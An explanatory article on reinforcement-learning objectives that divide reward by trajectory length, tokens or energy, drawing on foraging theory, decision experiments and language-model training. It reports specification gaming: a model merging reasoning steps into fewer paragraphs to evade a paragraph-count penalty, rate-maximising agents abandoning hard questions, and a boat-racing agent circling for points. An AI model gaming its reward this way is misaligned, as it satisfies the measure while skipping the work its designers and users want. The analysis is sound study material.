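# Dividing reward by trajectory length or total activity: when it teaches agents short, high-reward behaviour and when it teaches shortcuts

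## What does it mean to divide reward by activity?

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical score called reward. The agent may be a robot, a player in a video game or a language model that answers questions. Its designer usually trains it to collect as much reward as possible on each attempt at a task, however long the attempt takes. The designer can instead divide the reward for each attempt by the steps, words, time or energy used. This often changes which behaviour is best, and it tends to favour short attempts that collect a lot of reward for their length. The agent sometimes learns to work without waste and sometimes learns to skip part of the work.

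### How an agent learns from reward

A trajectory is one complete run of an agent. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, which is often zero. This repeats until the run reaches an end state. In the running example from *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), an agent moves one square at a time through a small office building and has to fetch coffee and carry it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The agent earns a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee, which ends the run. The run also ends, with no reward, if the agent steps on a decoration.

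People who work on games and robots call such a run an episode. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) describes the usual convention, in which the environment resets to a starting state after each episode. For a language model, the trajectory is a response and each step is one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The reward commonly arrives only at the end, when a checker compares the final answer with the correct one.

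Let R be the total reward along one trajectory. Let L be the activity we divide by, a positive quantity measured in steps, tokens, tool calls (requests an agent sends to outside software, such as a search engine), seconds or joules.

The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. In every state, the policy gives each available action a probability, so the same policy can produce both short and long runs. Training goals therefore use an average over all the runs a policy would produce, written E[ ].

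Most of the relevant training methods are policy gradient methods. They sample trajectories from the current policy, score each one, and compare the scores with a reference score called the baseline. They then make the actions in trajectories that score above the baseline more likely, and the actions in those that score below it less likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common choice for language models, uses the average reward of several responses to the same question as the baseline.

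Suppose a model answers a question four times and gets it right once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the baseline is their mean, 0.25. A trajectory's advantage is its reward minus the baseline, so the right answer gets 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) explains that the sign of the advantage determines whether a response's tokens become more or less likely, and its size determines how strongly. The same advantage applies to every token in the response, including those that contributed nothing to the answer.

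The procedure works the same way with any score, so a designer who wants reward per token can replace R with R/L and change nothing else. A designer can also include activity elsewhere, but the resulting objectives differ.

### The objectives

The standard goal is to maximize E[R], the expected total reward. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as the appropriate goal when every trajectory is sure to end. Trajectory length affects E[R] only when extra steps change the reward, and in language models they often don't. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that a correct answer earns the same reward at 50 tokens as at 2,000.

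The mean of ratios, E[R/L], divides each trajectory's reward R by its length L and then averages over trajectories. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, a correct 50-token response scores 0.02 and a correct 2,000-token response scores 0.0005. When L counts steps, R/L is the mean reward per step within one run. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) lists this mean among objectives that are not plain sums of rewards. Standard algorithms are designed to maximize a sum, so Nägele, Olle and colleagues convert the problem into one. The agent keeps a running record of the reward and the steps so far, and at each step it receives the change in the running mean as its reward.

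The ratio of means, E[R]/E[L], averages reward and activity separately, then divides the first average by the second. When episodes repeat one after another, it gives the long-run reward rate, which is total reward divided by total activity. For agents that never stop, *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a similar measure, the average reward per time step over an ever longer horizon, because an endless run has no finite total reward to maximise.

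Penalizing activity instead of dividing by it gives E[R] − λE[L], which subtracts a fixed amount λ for each unit of activity. In *Beyond Token Length*, Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025) write their goal for language models in this form, as correctness minus λ times a cost of the response. If a correct answer is worth 1 and λ is 0.001 per token, using a thousand tokens cancels the reward for a correct answer.

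Loss normalisation also divides by length, but it applies to the policy gradient update rather than the reward. The update sums one contribution from each token of a response, and loss normalisation divides that sum by the number of tokens. If two correct responses have 100 and 1,000 tokens and the same advantage of 0.5, each token in the long response gets a tenth of the weight of each token in the short one. Both responses still have a reward of 1, and the baseline is unchanged.

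*Not all tokens are needed(NAT)* (2026) also shows that a method can change the policy update without changing the reward. NAT computes reward and advantage from the full response, then updates the policy on only a random subset of its tokens, which saves computation during training.

Objectives that divide reward by activity have no single name in the literature, and some of the names in use have more than one meaning. In *Optimal Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes for Efficiency with Surveillance Tasks*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2024) use "ratio objective" and "efficiency" for accumulated reward divided by accumulated cost in the long run. Psychologists who study quick decisions call much the same quantity the "reward rate".

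In work on language models, Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues (2025) define "token efficiency" in *Sample More to Think Less* as the ratio of reward to response length. They use this ratio only to select which responses the model learns from, and compute the advantages of those responses from undivided rewards. *DLER* (2025) uses the terms "intelligence per token" and "accuracy-to-token efficiency". In *Not all tokens are needed*, "token efficient" refers to updates that use fewer computing resources, not to short answers.

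"Reward per step" is also ambiguous. Toro Icarte and colleagues plot average reward per step to show their agents' performance, but they train those agents on a discounted sum of rewards, in which later rewards count for less. Readers have to check whether each of these phrases describes the training goal, a filter on the training data or only the vertical axis of a chart.

### One attempt, or a hundred steps

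Suppose an agent can do a task in two ways. Option A takes 4 steps and earns 6, while option B takes 10 steps and earns 10. B has the higher total reward, but A has the higher reward per step, 1.5 against 1.0. (All runs of the same option are identical here, so the mean of ratios equals the ratio of means. The two can differ when lengths vary from run to run.) If we instead subtract a penalty λ for each step, the better option depends on λ. B scores higher at λ = 0.5 (5 against 4), and A scores higher at λ = 1 (2 against 0).

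Which option is better depends on what happens when the episode ends, which the example so far leaves out. Suppose the agent has 100 steps in total and a new episode starts as soon as the last one ends. It can then complete option A 25 times for a reward of 150, or option B 10 times for a reward of 100. If the agent gets only one attempt, B is better because it earns 10 while A earns 6, and the agent can't use the six steps A saves to earn more.

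So the ratio is the right measure when the agent uses saved steps for further attempts that are as rewarding as the present one. If those steps go unused, total reward is the right measure. The figure of 150 also assumes instant restarts, and A's lead would shrink if every run needed setup time.

Experiments on human decision-making contain the same contrast. In *People are at least as good at optimizing reward rate*, Taylor, Brown and Evans (2025) asked volunteers to judge whether a cloud of dots on a screen was drifting to the top left or the top right. A person who waits longer before answering sees more evidence and makes fewer mistakes. Some volunteers made as many judgements as they could in blocks of 60 seconds, while others worked through blocks of 40 judgements at their own pace.

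In the timed blocks, the strategy that earns the most correct answers also has the highest reward rate, because a quicker answer leaves time for another question. In the 40-judgement blocks, extreme caution earns the most correct answers, because slow answers don't reduce the number of questions. The highest reward rate still requires balancing speed and accuracy.

*A theoretical analysis of the reward rate optimality of collapsing decision criteria* (Boehm, van Maanen and colleagues, 2019) assumes that every trial lasts equally long, however quickly the person responds. The denominator is then constant, so the behaviour that maximises average reward, minus any penalties along the way, also maximises the reward rate. Division can change an agent's behaviour only if the agent has some influence over L.

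It isn't always obvious which case an artificial agent is in. A robot that sorts parcels all day is clearly in the timed block. For a user with one hard question, a language model's answer is a single attempt, but the company that runs the model can use the saved computing time to answer someone else's question. Dividing reward by steps is useful only after someone has decided whose steps they are and who gets to use the ones left over.

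### What counts as activity

The designer also chooses what L measures. Chen and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that should collect a lot of rubbish while conserving energy. If L counts every action as 1, their ratio is the ordinary average reward per step, and a heavy manoeuvre adds no more to L than a light one. If L measures energy, the heavy manoeuvre adds more, and a different route through the building may have the highest ratio even though the reward for rubbish is unchanged.

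The psychologists specify what their denominators include, which makes them useful examples. Taylor and colleagues divide accuracy by the average time per trial, which includes the response, the gap before the next trial, the feedback display and an extra delay after errors. In their first experiment, "Incorrect" stayed on screen for 1.5 seconds and "Correct" for half a second, so a hasty mistake used up time as well as losing the point. If they had counted only response time, the mistake would have lost only the point, and a faster, sloppier strategy would have scored better.

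*Dynamic Excitatory and Inhibitory Gain Modulation* describes a similar experiment with monkeys, in which reaction time is only one of the seven intervals that make up a trial. The intervals run from the wait for the animal to fix its gaze to the pause before the next trial.

Dividing reward by L discourages only the activity that L measures. If L counts tool calls but not tokens, an agent can write ten pages of speculation to avoid a single search. If L counts only tokens, the agent can run dozens of searches, as long as the requests are short. Dividing by energy used gives a robot almost no reason to hurry, since standing still uses little energy. These behaviours follow from what the designer left out of L, not from the agent misreading its objective.

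Wu and colleagues saw this happen in training. They subtract a penalty instead of dividing, but both methods require choosing what to count. They wanted to shorten a language model's reasoning by penalizing reasoning steps, and because steps are hard to count automatically, they counted paragraphs. To check this substitute, they had another model count the steps in 2,000 responses, and found a correlation of 0.661 with the number of paragraphs.

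Early in training the model dropped redundant steps, as intended. Later it began to merge several steps into one paragraph, so the number of paragraphs levelled off, the paragraphs grew longer, and the total length stopped falling. With a penalty ten times as large, the merging began sooner and the final responses were longer. The researchers' remedy was to halt training once the responses stopped getting shorter. The correlation between the number of paragraphs and the number of steps came from a model that had not yet trained under the penalty, so it could not show whether the two would stay correlated once the model was penalized for each paragraph.

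Counting tokens instead of paragraphs would close that loophole, since merging paragraphs saves hardly any tokens. Wu and colleagues tried it. On MATH500, a set of 500 hard mathematics problems, the model trained with paragraph counts got 92.0% right with an average of 1,353 tokens, and the model trained with token counts got 64.2% right with an average of 598.

They take this as evidence that a direct penalty on length harms accuracy. That may be right, but the comparison changes both the unit of the penalty and its size. At the coefficients they report, ten tokens carry the same penalty as one paragraph. A paragraph of reasoning normally runs to more than ten tokens, so the model penalized per token was probably also penalized much more heavily. We can't tell from these figures how much of the lost accuracy comes from the unit and how much from the size of the penalty.

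## Why does dividing by activity favour short trajectories?

On most tasks, the first steps earn more than the later ones. An agent that maximises reward per step stops sooner than one that maximises total reward, which keeps working as long as another step earns anything, because a step that earns less than the average so far lowers the average. How much sooner it stops depends on how quickly the rewards fall and how much activity each attempt uses before the work begins.

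### The stopping condition

Suppose an agent does the same kind of task over and over. Let g(t) be the expected reward from an episode in which it works for t steps. Let s be the setup cost, the activity that goes into every episode whatever the agent does, such as resetting, travelling or reading the task. An episode then uses s + t steps, and the reward rate is

g(t) / (s + t).

To find the best t, we differentiate this and set the result to zero. The quotient rule leaves g′(t)(s + t) − g(t) = 0, which rearranges to

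g′(t) = g(t) / (s + t).

The left side is the reward per step from a little more work, and the right side is the average reward per step over the whole episode, including setup. Another step raises the average only if it yields more than the average, so the agent should stop when the two sides are equal. An agent that maximises total reward keeps working until g′(t) falls to zero.

Ecologists call this condition the marginal value theorem. Eric Charnov published it in 1976 to describe an animal that feeds in scattered patches, such as a bird moving from bush to bush. The bird gradually depletes each bush as it feeds, and it finds no food on the way to the next one. It should leave a bush when its intake rate falls to the "average capture rate for the habitat" (Charnov, quoted in Dunning, *Meeting the Assumptions of Foraging Models*). *How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes*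 (Calcagno, Mailleret and colleagues, 2013) gives the same equation with travel time in place of s.

A graph in *A random walk on Area Restricted Search* (2020) shows the condition by plotting reward against time. The curve stays at zero while the animal travels, then climbs and flattens as the patch runs out. A straight line from the origin to any point on the curve has a slope equal to the reward rate for leaving at that point. The steepest such line just touches the curve, and the two have the same slope there.

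The condition is slightly circular, since the average rate depends on when the animal leaves and the best time to leave depends on the average rate. To deal with this, *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats* tries a fixed value for the average rate, works out when to leave each patch at that value, and adds up the reward a simulated forager collects and the time it takes when it leaves at those moments.

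Stephens (1990), in *Foraging Theory*, warns against reading the theorem as an instruction to measure the current rate and leave when it matches the average. The equation describes the outcome of a good strategy but doesn't specify how the animal reaches it. Similarly, if training works well, an agent learns to stop near the right point without needing to compute either side of the equation.

Stephens also reviews tests of the theorem on real animals. The prediction that longer journeys between patches lead to longer stays held in almost all of them. Exact predictions did much worse. He and a colleague tabulated 125 foraging studies and found only 11 clear quantitative fits, although about 64% of the studies hadn't set out to test quantitative predictions. I would trust the theorem to predict the direction of a change in behaviour, but trust it much less to predict the size.

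Artificial agents can miss the optimum too. In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2022), agents stayed in their patches an average of 15.8 steps longer than the theorem's optimum. However, they were trained to maximise discounted rewards, which is a different goal from the one the theorem assumes. Discounting gives an agent an extra reason to stay, because it has to travel before it can collect any reward from the next patch.

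### What the setup cost does

If there is no setup cost and every step earns less than the one before, each further step lowers the average reward per step, g(t)/t. This average is therefore highest for the shortest episode the environment allows, which may be a single action or a single token.

To see how quickly the setup work s changes the best stopping point, let g(t) = 1 − e^(−t) be the probability that the agent has succeeded after t units of work. This probability rises quickly at first and then slowly approaches 1. The stopping condition becomes e^t = 1 + s + t, a special case of the equation that *Foraging Under Uncertainty Follows the Marginal Value Theorem with Bayesian Updating* uses for patches that deplete exponentially. The equation has no simple closed-form solution, but it is easy to solve numerically.

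| Setup cost s | Best working time t | Chance of success | Successes per unit of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 34% | 0.66 |
| 1 | 1.15 | 68% | 0.32 |
| 10 | 2.61 | 93% | 0.07 |

With a setup cost of 0.1, the best agent fails about two times in three because hurrying earns more successes per unit of activity, not because training failed. If it worked for 2.61 units each time, it would succeed 93% of the time but collect only about 0.34 successes per unit of activity, roughly half of what it gets by hurrying. Reducing the setup cost s to 0.001 lowers the best working time to 0.044 and the chance of success to about 4%.

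Calcagno and colleagues prove that the best length of stay always increases with travel time, even if travelling itself reduces the net gain. Longer gaps between trials have the same effect in experiments on human speed and accuracy.

The number of setup steps, s, also determines whether option A (4 steps, reward 6) or option B (10 steps, reward 10) has the higher reward rate. The rates are 6/(4 + s) and 10/(10 + s), which are equal at s = 5, and B's is higher when setup takes longer than that. For example, if setup takes 10 steps, an agent with 140 steps can complete A ten times for a reward of 60, or B seven times for a reward of 70.

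The stopping condition explains why the crossover comes at 5. Choosing B over A adds four units of reward over six more steps, or two thirds per step. With instant restarts, A averages 1.5 per step, so the extra steps would lower the agent's average. Once setup time brings A's average below two thirds, the extra steps raise the agent's average and B becomes the better choice.

So it matters a great deal whether L includes the setup. A designer who divides by the tokens in a response sets s to zero, even if the model had to read a 5,000-token document first. Reading the document uses compute that the objective leaves out, so the best response under that objective is shorter than the one that gives the most reward per unit of total compute.

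Raising the reward for success doesn't make the agent work longer. If every success is worth twice as much, both sides of the stopping condition double and the best t stays the same. Calcagno and colleagues prove this for any shape of reward curve, provided that all patches are alike. Under a fixed penalty per step, by contrast, doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the penalty, and the agent works longer.

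Setup time may also grow with the length of the episode. *Optimal diving* extends the theorem to animals that feed under water and need longer at the surface after a longer dive. If each extra minute of diving adds half a minute of recovery, an extra minute of feeding takes a minute and a half in total. The animal should therefore surface when its rate of gain has fallen to 1.5 times the long-run average, which is earlier than under Charnov's condition. The same applies to a robot that has to recharge in proportion to its working time.

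### Easy tasks and hard tasks

On average, language models fit the pattern of diminishing returns fairly well. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) controlled how long two reasoning models thought about mathematics problems, by appending the word "Wait" if a model tried to stop early and forcing it to answer when its budget ran out. One of the models, R1-32B, gained 3.2% in accuracy for every 500 tokens early in its reasoning. Beyond 12,000 tokens, more thinking made the answers worse.

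The averages cover very different problems. Accuracy on easy ones peaked at about 1,500 tokens, while accuracy on the hardest kept improving up to about 8,000. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found a similar contrast between tests. Extra reasoning effort brought sharply diminishing returns in every family of models with adjustable effort. On AIME, a mathematics competition, even the highest setting still brought substantial gains, whereas on MMLU-Pro, which relies more on recall, the gains from extra effort collapsed. Accuracy and total reward peak at the same length, but with diminishing returns, the ratio of reward to length peaks at a shorter one.

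When tasks differ, the theorem can imply that some aren't worth doing. Calcagno and colleagues give the version for a habitat with several kinds of patch, where the forager maximises average gain divided by average time (the ratio of means). The forager should leave each patch it uses when its rate of gain there falls to the average for the whole habitat. If a patch starts out below that average, the forager should leave it as soon as it arrives.

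Suppose half of an agent's questions are easy, with the success curve 1 − e^(−t), and half are hard, taking ten times as long to reach the same chance of success. Each question also takes 1 unit of setup. If all the questions were hard, the agent would do best to spend 4.2 units on each and get 34% of them right. With the easy questions mixed in, it does best to spend 1.5 units on each easy question and none on the hard ones, which gives an average of 0.22 correct answers per unit. Work on a hard question yields only 0.1 per unit even at the start, so the agent does better to move on to the next easy one.

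An agent that maximised total reward would keep working on both easy and hard questions. An agent that maximises the rate of reward gives up on the hard ones, which are half of the total, even though it could solve them, because it gets reward faster from the easy ones. This may be right for an animal choosing among bushes, but a person who has asked a hard question will probably still want an answer.

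An agent often can't tell at first which questions are hard. Stephens says a forager may leave a patch because it is running out or because experience has shown that it was poor to begin with. An agent that has to work on a question for a while to find out how hard it is would do at least that much work on every question.

### When long trajectories win

Dividing by activity favours long trajectories instead when later steps earn more than earlier ones. If total reward is g(t) = t², the rate with no setup time is t²/t = t, so every extra step raises it and the agent should continue for as long as the environment allows. An example is a game in which each level is worth more than the last.

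The other common exception is a task that gives reward only on completion. If the office robot earns 1 for delivering coffee and the quickest safe route takes 12 steps, any shorter episode has a rate of zero. A delivery in exactly 12 steps has the highest rate, and slower deliveries have lower rates. Here the ratio favours the shortest complete delivery, which is probably what the designer wanted.

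Reasoning may have a similar threshold. *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (2026) models the usefulness of a language model's reasoning on a single question as zero until the response reaches some threshold length τ. After that it equals α(t − τ)e^(−β(t − τ)), where t is the response length, α sets how fast usefulness rises at first and β sets how soon it starts to fall. Suppose the threshold is 100 tokens and usefulness peaks at 700. The threshold works like a setup cost, because the agent has to generate 100 tokens before its reasoning is of any use. Even so, with no other setup cost, the ratio of usefulness to length is highest at 300 tokens, when usefulness has reached about 65% of its peak.

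The smooth average curves for language models may hide many such thresholds. If each question needs a fixed amount of work, and these amounts follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the proportion solved by time t is 1 − e^(−t). An agent that stops at t = 0.42 then solves the 34% of questions that need at most 0.42 units of work and quits partway through the rest.

A small reward early in an episode can undo the protection that a threshold gives. Suppose a multiple-choice question has four options. A one-token guess is right 25% of the time, and a thousand tokens of reasoning raise that to 90%. With no setup overhead, the guess earns 0.25 per token and the reasoning 0.0009. A setup overhead of about 383 tokens per episode would make the two equal. Even when most of the reward comes at the end, long episodes score higher per token only if short ones earn almost nothing, which depends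 on how the designer scores lucky guesses and partial work.

It also matters whether the agent can tell when it has finished. The table of setup activity assumes that the agent works for all t units even if it finds the answer sooner. Suppose instead that it recognises success and stops at once. For the curve 1 − e^(−t), the chance of succeeding in the next moment is the same however long the agent has already worked. Giving up would only mean repeating the setup, so the best plan is to continue until it succeeds. With s = 1, an agent that can check its work always succeeds and earns 0.5 per unit of activity, while one that can't does best with a 68% success rate and earns 0.32. The pull towards short episodes therefore comes partly from the agent not knowing whether it has succeeded, and a reliable way to check answers would weaken it.

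### Negative rewards

So far every reward has been zero or positive. If R is negative, a longer trajectory with the same R has a higher R/L, because dividing a negative number by a larger length brings it closer to zero. A reward of −10 is −1 per step over 10 steps, but −0.1 per step over 100. An agent that will fail anyway therefore scores better by taking more steps to fail. Long wrong answers in language-model training have a related cause.

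Designers often use negative rewards to make an agent finish quickly. A robot in a maze may receive −1 for every step until it finds the exit, so a path of L steps earns −L in total and the shortest path is best. Dividing by L removes this incentive, even though it was meant to favour short paths. Every trajectory then scores −1, so a path of 10 steps is no better than one of 10,000.

Adding the same constant to every trajectory's total reward can change which one the ratio favours. If we subtract 12 from the rewards of 6 for A and 10 for B, the totals become −6 and −2, and B is still ahead by 4. But the rewards per step are now −1.5 for A and −0.2 for B, so the ratio favours B instead of A. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number does not change the ranking. For an agent that makes a single attempt and maximises total reward, it makes no difference whether failure scores 0 and success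 1, or failure −1 and success 0. Under a ratio objective, the first choice favours quick successes and the second favours slow failures.

In machine translation, people have divided a translation's score by its length to get longer outputs. A neural translation system assigns each possible next word a probability based on the original sentence and the words already produced. The probability of a whole translation is the product of these probabilities. Programs usually add their logarithms instead, which are never positive, so each extra word lowers the total or leaves it unchanged. *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) explains that such systems therefore tend to favour short sentences.

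A better search makes the problem worse. The translation system can't examine every possible sentence, so it uses beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most promising partial translations at each step. With a wider beam, it finds more of the short sentences that score well. *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) treats overly short translations as closely related to another problem, which is that widening the beam often makes translations worse even though it should improve them.

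Dividing the sum by the number of words corrects the bias. Suppose one candidate has four words, each with a probability of 0.5, and another has ten words, each with a probability of 0.7. The logarithms add up to −2.77 for the short candidate and −3.57 for the long one, so the undivided score favours the short one. Dividing by length gives −0.69 and −0.36, which favours the long one. The same division shortens episodes when rewards are positive, but it has the opposite effect here because every term in the sum is negative.

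There are alternatives to dividing by the full length. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, describes dividing by the length raised to an adjustable power, which lets an engineer choose how strongly length counts, and adding a fixed bonus for each word. In the example above, any bonus over about 0.13 per word would favour the ten-word candidate. *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* compared the two common corrections and found that the bonus did slightly better than division. Both change only how the system picks a sentence after training, so they show how the arithmetic works but not what an agent would learn.

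### Tasks that never end

Some tasks have no final step, such as choosing a route for a cargo ship that sails from port to port indefinitely. Each voyage brings in a known profit and takes a known number of days, and the owner wants the highest long-run profit per day. Textbooks call this the tramp steamer problem, after ships that have no fixed schedule.

Suppose there are three ports, X, Y and Z, and five possible voyages:

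- X to Y earns 9 and takes 2 days.
- Y to X loses 1 and takes 2 days.
- Y to Z earns 4 and takes 1 day.
- Z to Y earns 5 and takes 2 days.
- Z to X earns 2 and takes 3 days.

The best plan is to keep repeating the loop with the highest ratio of profit to days. With only three ports, a ship on any long route must return to one of them within three voyages, which completes a loop. Removing that loop, joining the ends and repeating the process divides the whole route into simple loops, plus a short leftover stretch that hardly matters over many years. The route's profit per day is an average of the loops' rates, weighted by the time spent on each, so it can't be higher than the best loop's rate.

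| Loop | Profit | Days | Profit per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, X | 8 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Y, Z, Y | 9 | 3 | 3.0 |
| X, Y, Z, X | 15 | 6 | 2.5 |

The ship should shuttle between Y and Z. The loop through all three ports brings in more per round, but over 60 days it earns 150, while the shuttle earns 180. The most profitable voyage, from X to Y, isn't part of the shuttle because getting back to X takes too long, so a ship that starts in X will make that voyage once and never return. A loop can also leave out whatever the designer cared about, as happened with the boat-racing agent that circled for points.

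With three ports we can list every loop, but the number of loops grows very quickly as ports are added. *Improved Algorithms for Computing the Cycle of Minimum Cost-to-Time Ratio* (2017) describes the standard way to avoid listing them all, which goes back to Dantzig, Blattner and Rao and to Lawler. The method minimises costs, but reversing the signs makes it maximise profits. We pick a trial rate λ and subtract λ from each loop's profit for every day at sea. If some loop still makes a profit, the best rate is higher than λ. If every loop makes a loss, the best rate is lower. If the best loop breaks even, λ is the best rate and that loop earns it.

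At λ = 2.5, the loop between Y and Z has 9 − 7.5 = 1.5 left over, so the best rate must be higher. At λ = 3, that loop has 0 left over, and the other two have −4 and −3. The method doesn't need to list the loops, because there are fast ways to check whether any loop has a positive amount left over. *Strongly Polynomial Parallel Work-Depth Tradeoffs for Directed SSSP* (2025) is recent work on faster algorithms for the problem.

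If every voyage takes one day, the ratio is the average profit per voyage, and Karp's direct method applies. *Discovering Interesting Cycles in Directed Graphs* (2019) explains that the method's running time grows in proportion to the number of ports times the number of voyages.

Repeated episodes fit the same description if the start of an episode is treated as a port and each way of doing the task as a loop that leaves the start and returns to it through the reset. Options A and B are then loops of 4 + s and 10 + s steps that share the s setup steps.

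The argument about loops assumes that every move has only one possible outcome. When chance plays a part, the agent can't commit to one loop and needs a policy that tells it what to do wherever it ends up. *Synthesizing Systems with Optimal Average-Case Behavior for Ratio Objectives* (von Essen and Jobstmann, 2011) finds the best such policy for long-run ratios by solving a fractional linear program, which optimises one weighted sum divided by another. The paper's definition of the ratio ignores any finite stretch at the beginning. This is harmless if the agent runs for ever, but an agent that runs for only a few hundred steps may lose more by travelling to the best loop than it can gain there.

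## How do the two kinds of average, a price and a budget differ?

When run lengths vary, the mean of ratios and the ratio of means can rank two policies in opposite orders.

Suppose policies P and Q both earn a reward of 1 on every run. Half of P's runs take one step and the other half take 99, while Q's runs always take 10.

| Policy | Mean of ratios, E[R/L] | Ratio of means, E[R]/E[L] | Reward in 1,000 steps |
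|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.505 | 0.02 | about 20 |
| Q | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 |

P scores about five times as high as Q on the mean of ratios, but only a fifth as high on the ratio of means. P's runs average 50 steps, so with instant restarts it completes about 20 runs in 1,000 steps, while Q completes 100.

The mean of ratios counts every run equally, however long it lasted. Half of P's runs last one step, but these take up only 1% of its time. If we weight each run's reward per step by the time the run takes, P scores 1% × 1 + 99% × 1/99 = 0.02, which is the ratio of means.

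When length is measured in tokens, a correct answer also scores 0.01 if it takes 100 tokens and 0.0001 if it takes 10,000, so the mean of ratios gives the short success a hundred times the weight of the long one. Training on R/L therefore gives the largest gains for shortening successes that are already short. If P cut its slow runs from 99 steps to 49, its long-run rate would double, but its mean of ratios would only rise from 0.505 to 0.510. If its fast runs took two steps instead of one, its mean of ratios would fall by about half, while its long-run rate would barely change.

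Another difference is that the length of failed runs affects the ratio of means but not the mean of ratios. Suppose two policies each succeed half the time, earning a reward of 1 in 10 steps. One takes 10 steps to fail and the other takes 1,000. Both have a mean of ratios of 0.05, because a run with no reward scores zero at any length. The ratio of means is 0.05 for the first and just under 0.001 for the second. The mean of ratios therefore gives an agent no incentive to give up early on hopeless attempts.

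### The long-run rate

The renewal-reward theorem, a standard result in probability, shows why the ratio of means is the long-run rate. Suppose an agent with a fixed policy runs one episode after another, each independent of the rest, and that the average reward and average length are finite. After n episodes, its reward per unit of activity is

(R₁ + … + Rₙ) / (L₁ + … + Lₙ).

Dividing the top and bottom of this fraction by n doesn't change its value. The top becomes the average reward per episode, which approaches E[R] as n grows, and the bottom becomes the average length, which approaches E[L]. An unfinished episode at the end matters less and less. The theorem gives the long-run result, but an agent that runs only a few episodes can do much better or worse.

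If we group P's runs and add up each group's rewards and lengths before dividing, the average ratio moves towards the long-run rate as the groups get larger. It is 0.505 with one run per group, 0.26 with two, 0.084 with four, which is already below Q's score, and 0.024 with ten. So adding up rewards and tokens over a large batch before dividing gives something close to the long-run rate, while dividing run by run and then averaging doesn't.

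Chen and colleagues define efficiency as the expected value of the ratio of reward to cost, where each ratio covers an ever longer stretch of activity instead of a single episode. Although this resembles a mean of ratios, it gives the same result as a ratio of averages if the system always settles into one recurring set of states. Von Essen and Jobstmann prove that almost every endless run of such a system has the same ratio, which equals the average cost of one kind divided by the average cost of the other, so averaging over runs doesn't change it.

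The mean of ratios would be the true rate if P could toss a coin and then repeat the resulting kind of run for 99 steps. It would earn 99 or 1 over those steps, which averages 0.505 per step. An agent that answers a stream of different questions can't do this, since it won't get the same easy question 99 times.

Ecologists have argued about these two averages since the early 1980s, under the name "the fallacy of the averages". Foraging theory normally uses the ratio of means. In *Preferences for fixed and variable food sources* (1995), Melissa Bateson and Alex Kacelnik tested how starlings choose between two food sources. One always gave food after 20 seconds. The other gave the same amount after either 2.5 or 60.5 seconds, with equal probability, an average of 31.5 seconds. Each trial also included about 41 seconds of waiting and responding.

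Over whole trials, the fixed option gave about 19% more food per second. Bateson and Kacelnik chose the delays so that the mean of ratios over whole trials was the same for both options. The starlings strongly preferred the variable option, which neither average predicts. A mean of ratios that leaves out the setup time and counts only the delay before food does predict this preference, because a 2.5-second delay then scores eight times as much as a 20-second one. This doesn't show that starlings calculate such an average, and Bateson and Kacelnik thought a model of how birds remember time intervals explained more of their results.

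### The price inside a ratio

Most optimisation methods handle sums and differences more easily than ratios. Werner Dinkelbach's 1967 method replaces the ratio with a series of problems of the form E[R] − λE[L], where λ is the price of activity.

As in the cargo-ship calculation, the best possible rate, λ*, is the price at which the highest value of E[R] − λE[L] is exactly zero. Dinkelbach's contribution is a rule for choosing the next guess, which is the reward rate of the policy that has just won. With options A (4 steps, reward 6) and B (10 steps, reward 10) and no setup cost, we can start at λ = 1.0, which is B's own rate:

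- At λ = 1.0, A is worth 6 − 4 = 2 and B is worth 10 − 10 = 0. A wins, and its rate is 1.5.
- At λ = 1.5, A is worth 6 − 6 = 0 and B is worth 10 − 15 = −5. The highest value is zero, so the search ends with λ* = 1.5.

As long as the winning policy has a positive value, its rate is higher than the current price, so the price rises each round. With a finite number of policies, the method eventually reaches the best one.

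At the final price, maximising the ratio and subtracting a penalty lead to the same best policy. (The average rate in the marginal value theorem is this same price.) The two goals come apart while the agent is still learning. If we differentiate the ratio of means with respect to the policy's parameters, the quotient rule gives

∇(E[R]/E[L]) = (∇E[R] − λ∇E[L]) / E[L], where λ = E[R]/E[L].

Each training step on the ratio moves the policy in the same direction as a step on the penalised goal, with the agent's current reward rate as the price. This price rises as the agent improves, whereas a fixed penalty stays at the value the designer chose.

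This can change which tasks the agent attempts. Take the earlier mix of questions, half easy and half hard, with 1 unit of setup each. Suppose the agent is at first equally slow at both kinds. Its best plan is to spend about 4.2 units on every question, which gives a rate of 0.066. It then learns to answer the easy questions ten times faster, and its best rate rises to 0.22. Work on a hard question still yields 0.1 per unit at the start, which is above the old price of 0.066 but below the new price of 0.22. The agent now does best to skip every hard question, even though it is no worse at them than before. With a fixed price of 0.066, it would continue to spend 4.2 units on each hard question.

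The mean of ratios gives each run its own price per unit of activity, rather than one price for all runs. That price is the run's reward divided by its length, R/L, because a small change in reward and length changes R/L in proportion to the change in reward minus R/L times the change in length. If a correct answer scores 1, the price of an extra token is 0.01 in a correct 100-token answer, 0.0001 in a correct 10,000-token answer, and zero in a wrong answer that scores zero.

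An agent trained on the mean of ratios must also account for past steps. Suppose it can take one more step that earns 1. If it has earned 6 in 4 steps, the extra step lowers its average from 1.5 to 1.4, so it should stop. If it has earned 6 in 40 steps, the extra step raises its average from 0.15 to 0.17, so it should continue. Under the ratio of means, the agent would compare the extra reward of 1 with λ* in both cases, regardless of the steps already taken. The mean of ratios therefore gives the agent a reason to work longer after a slow start, even when the opportunities ahead are the same.

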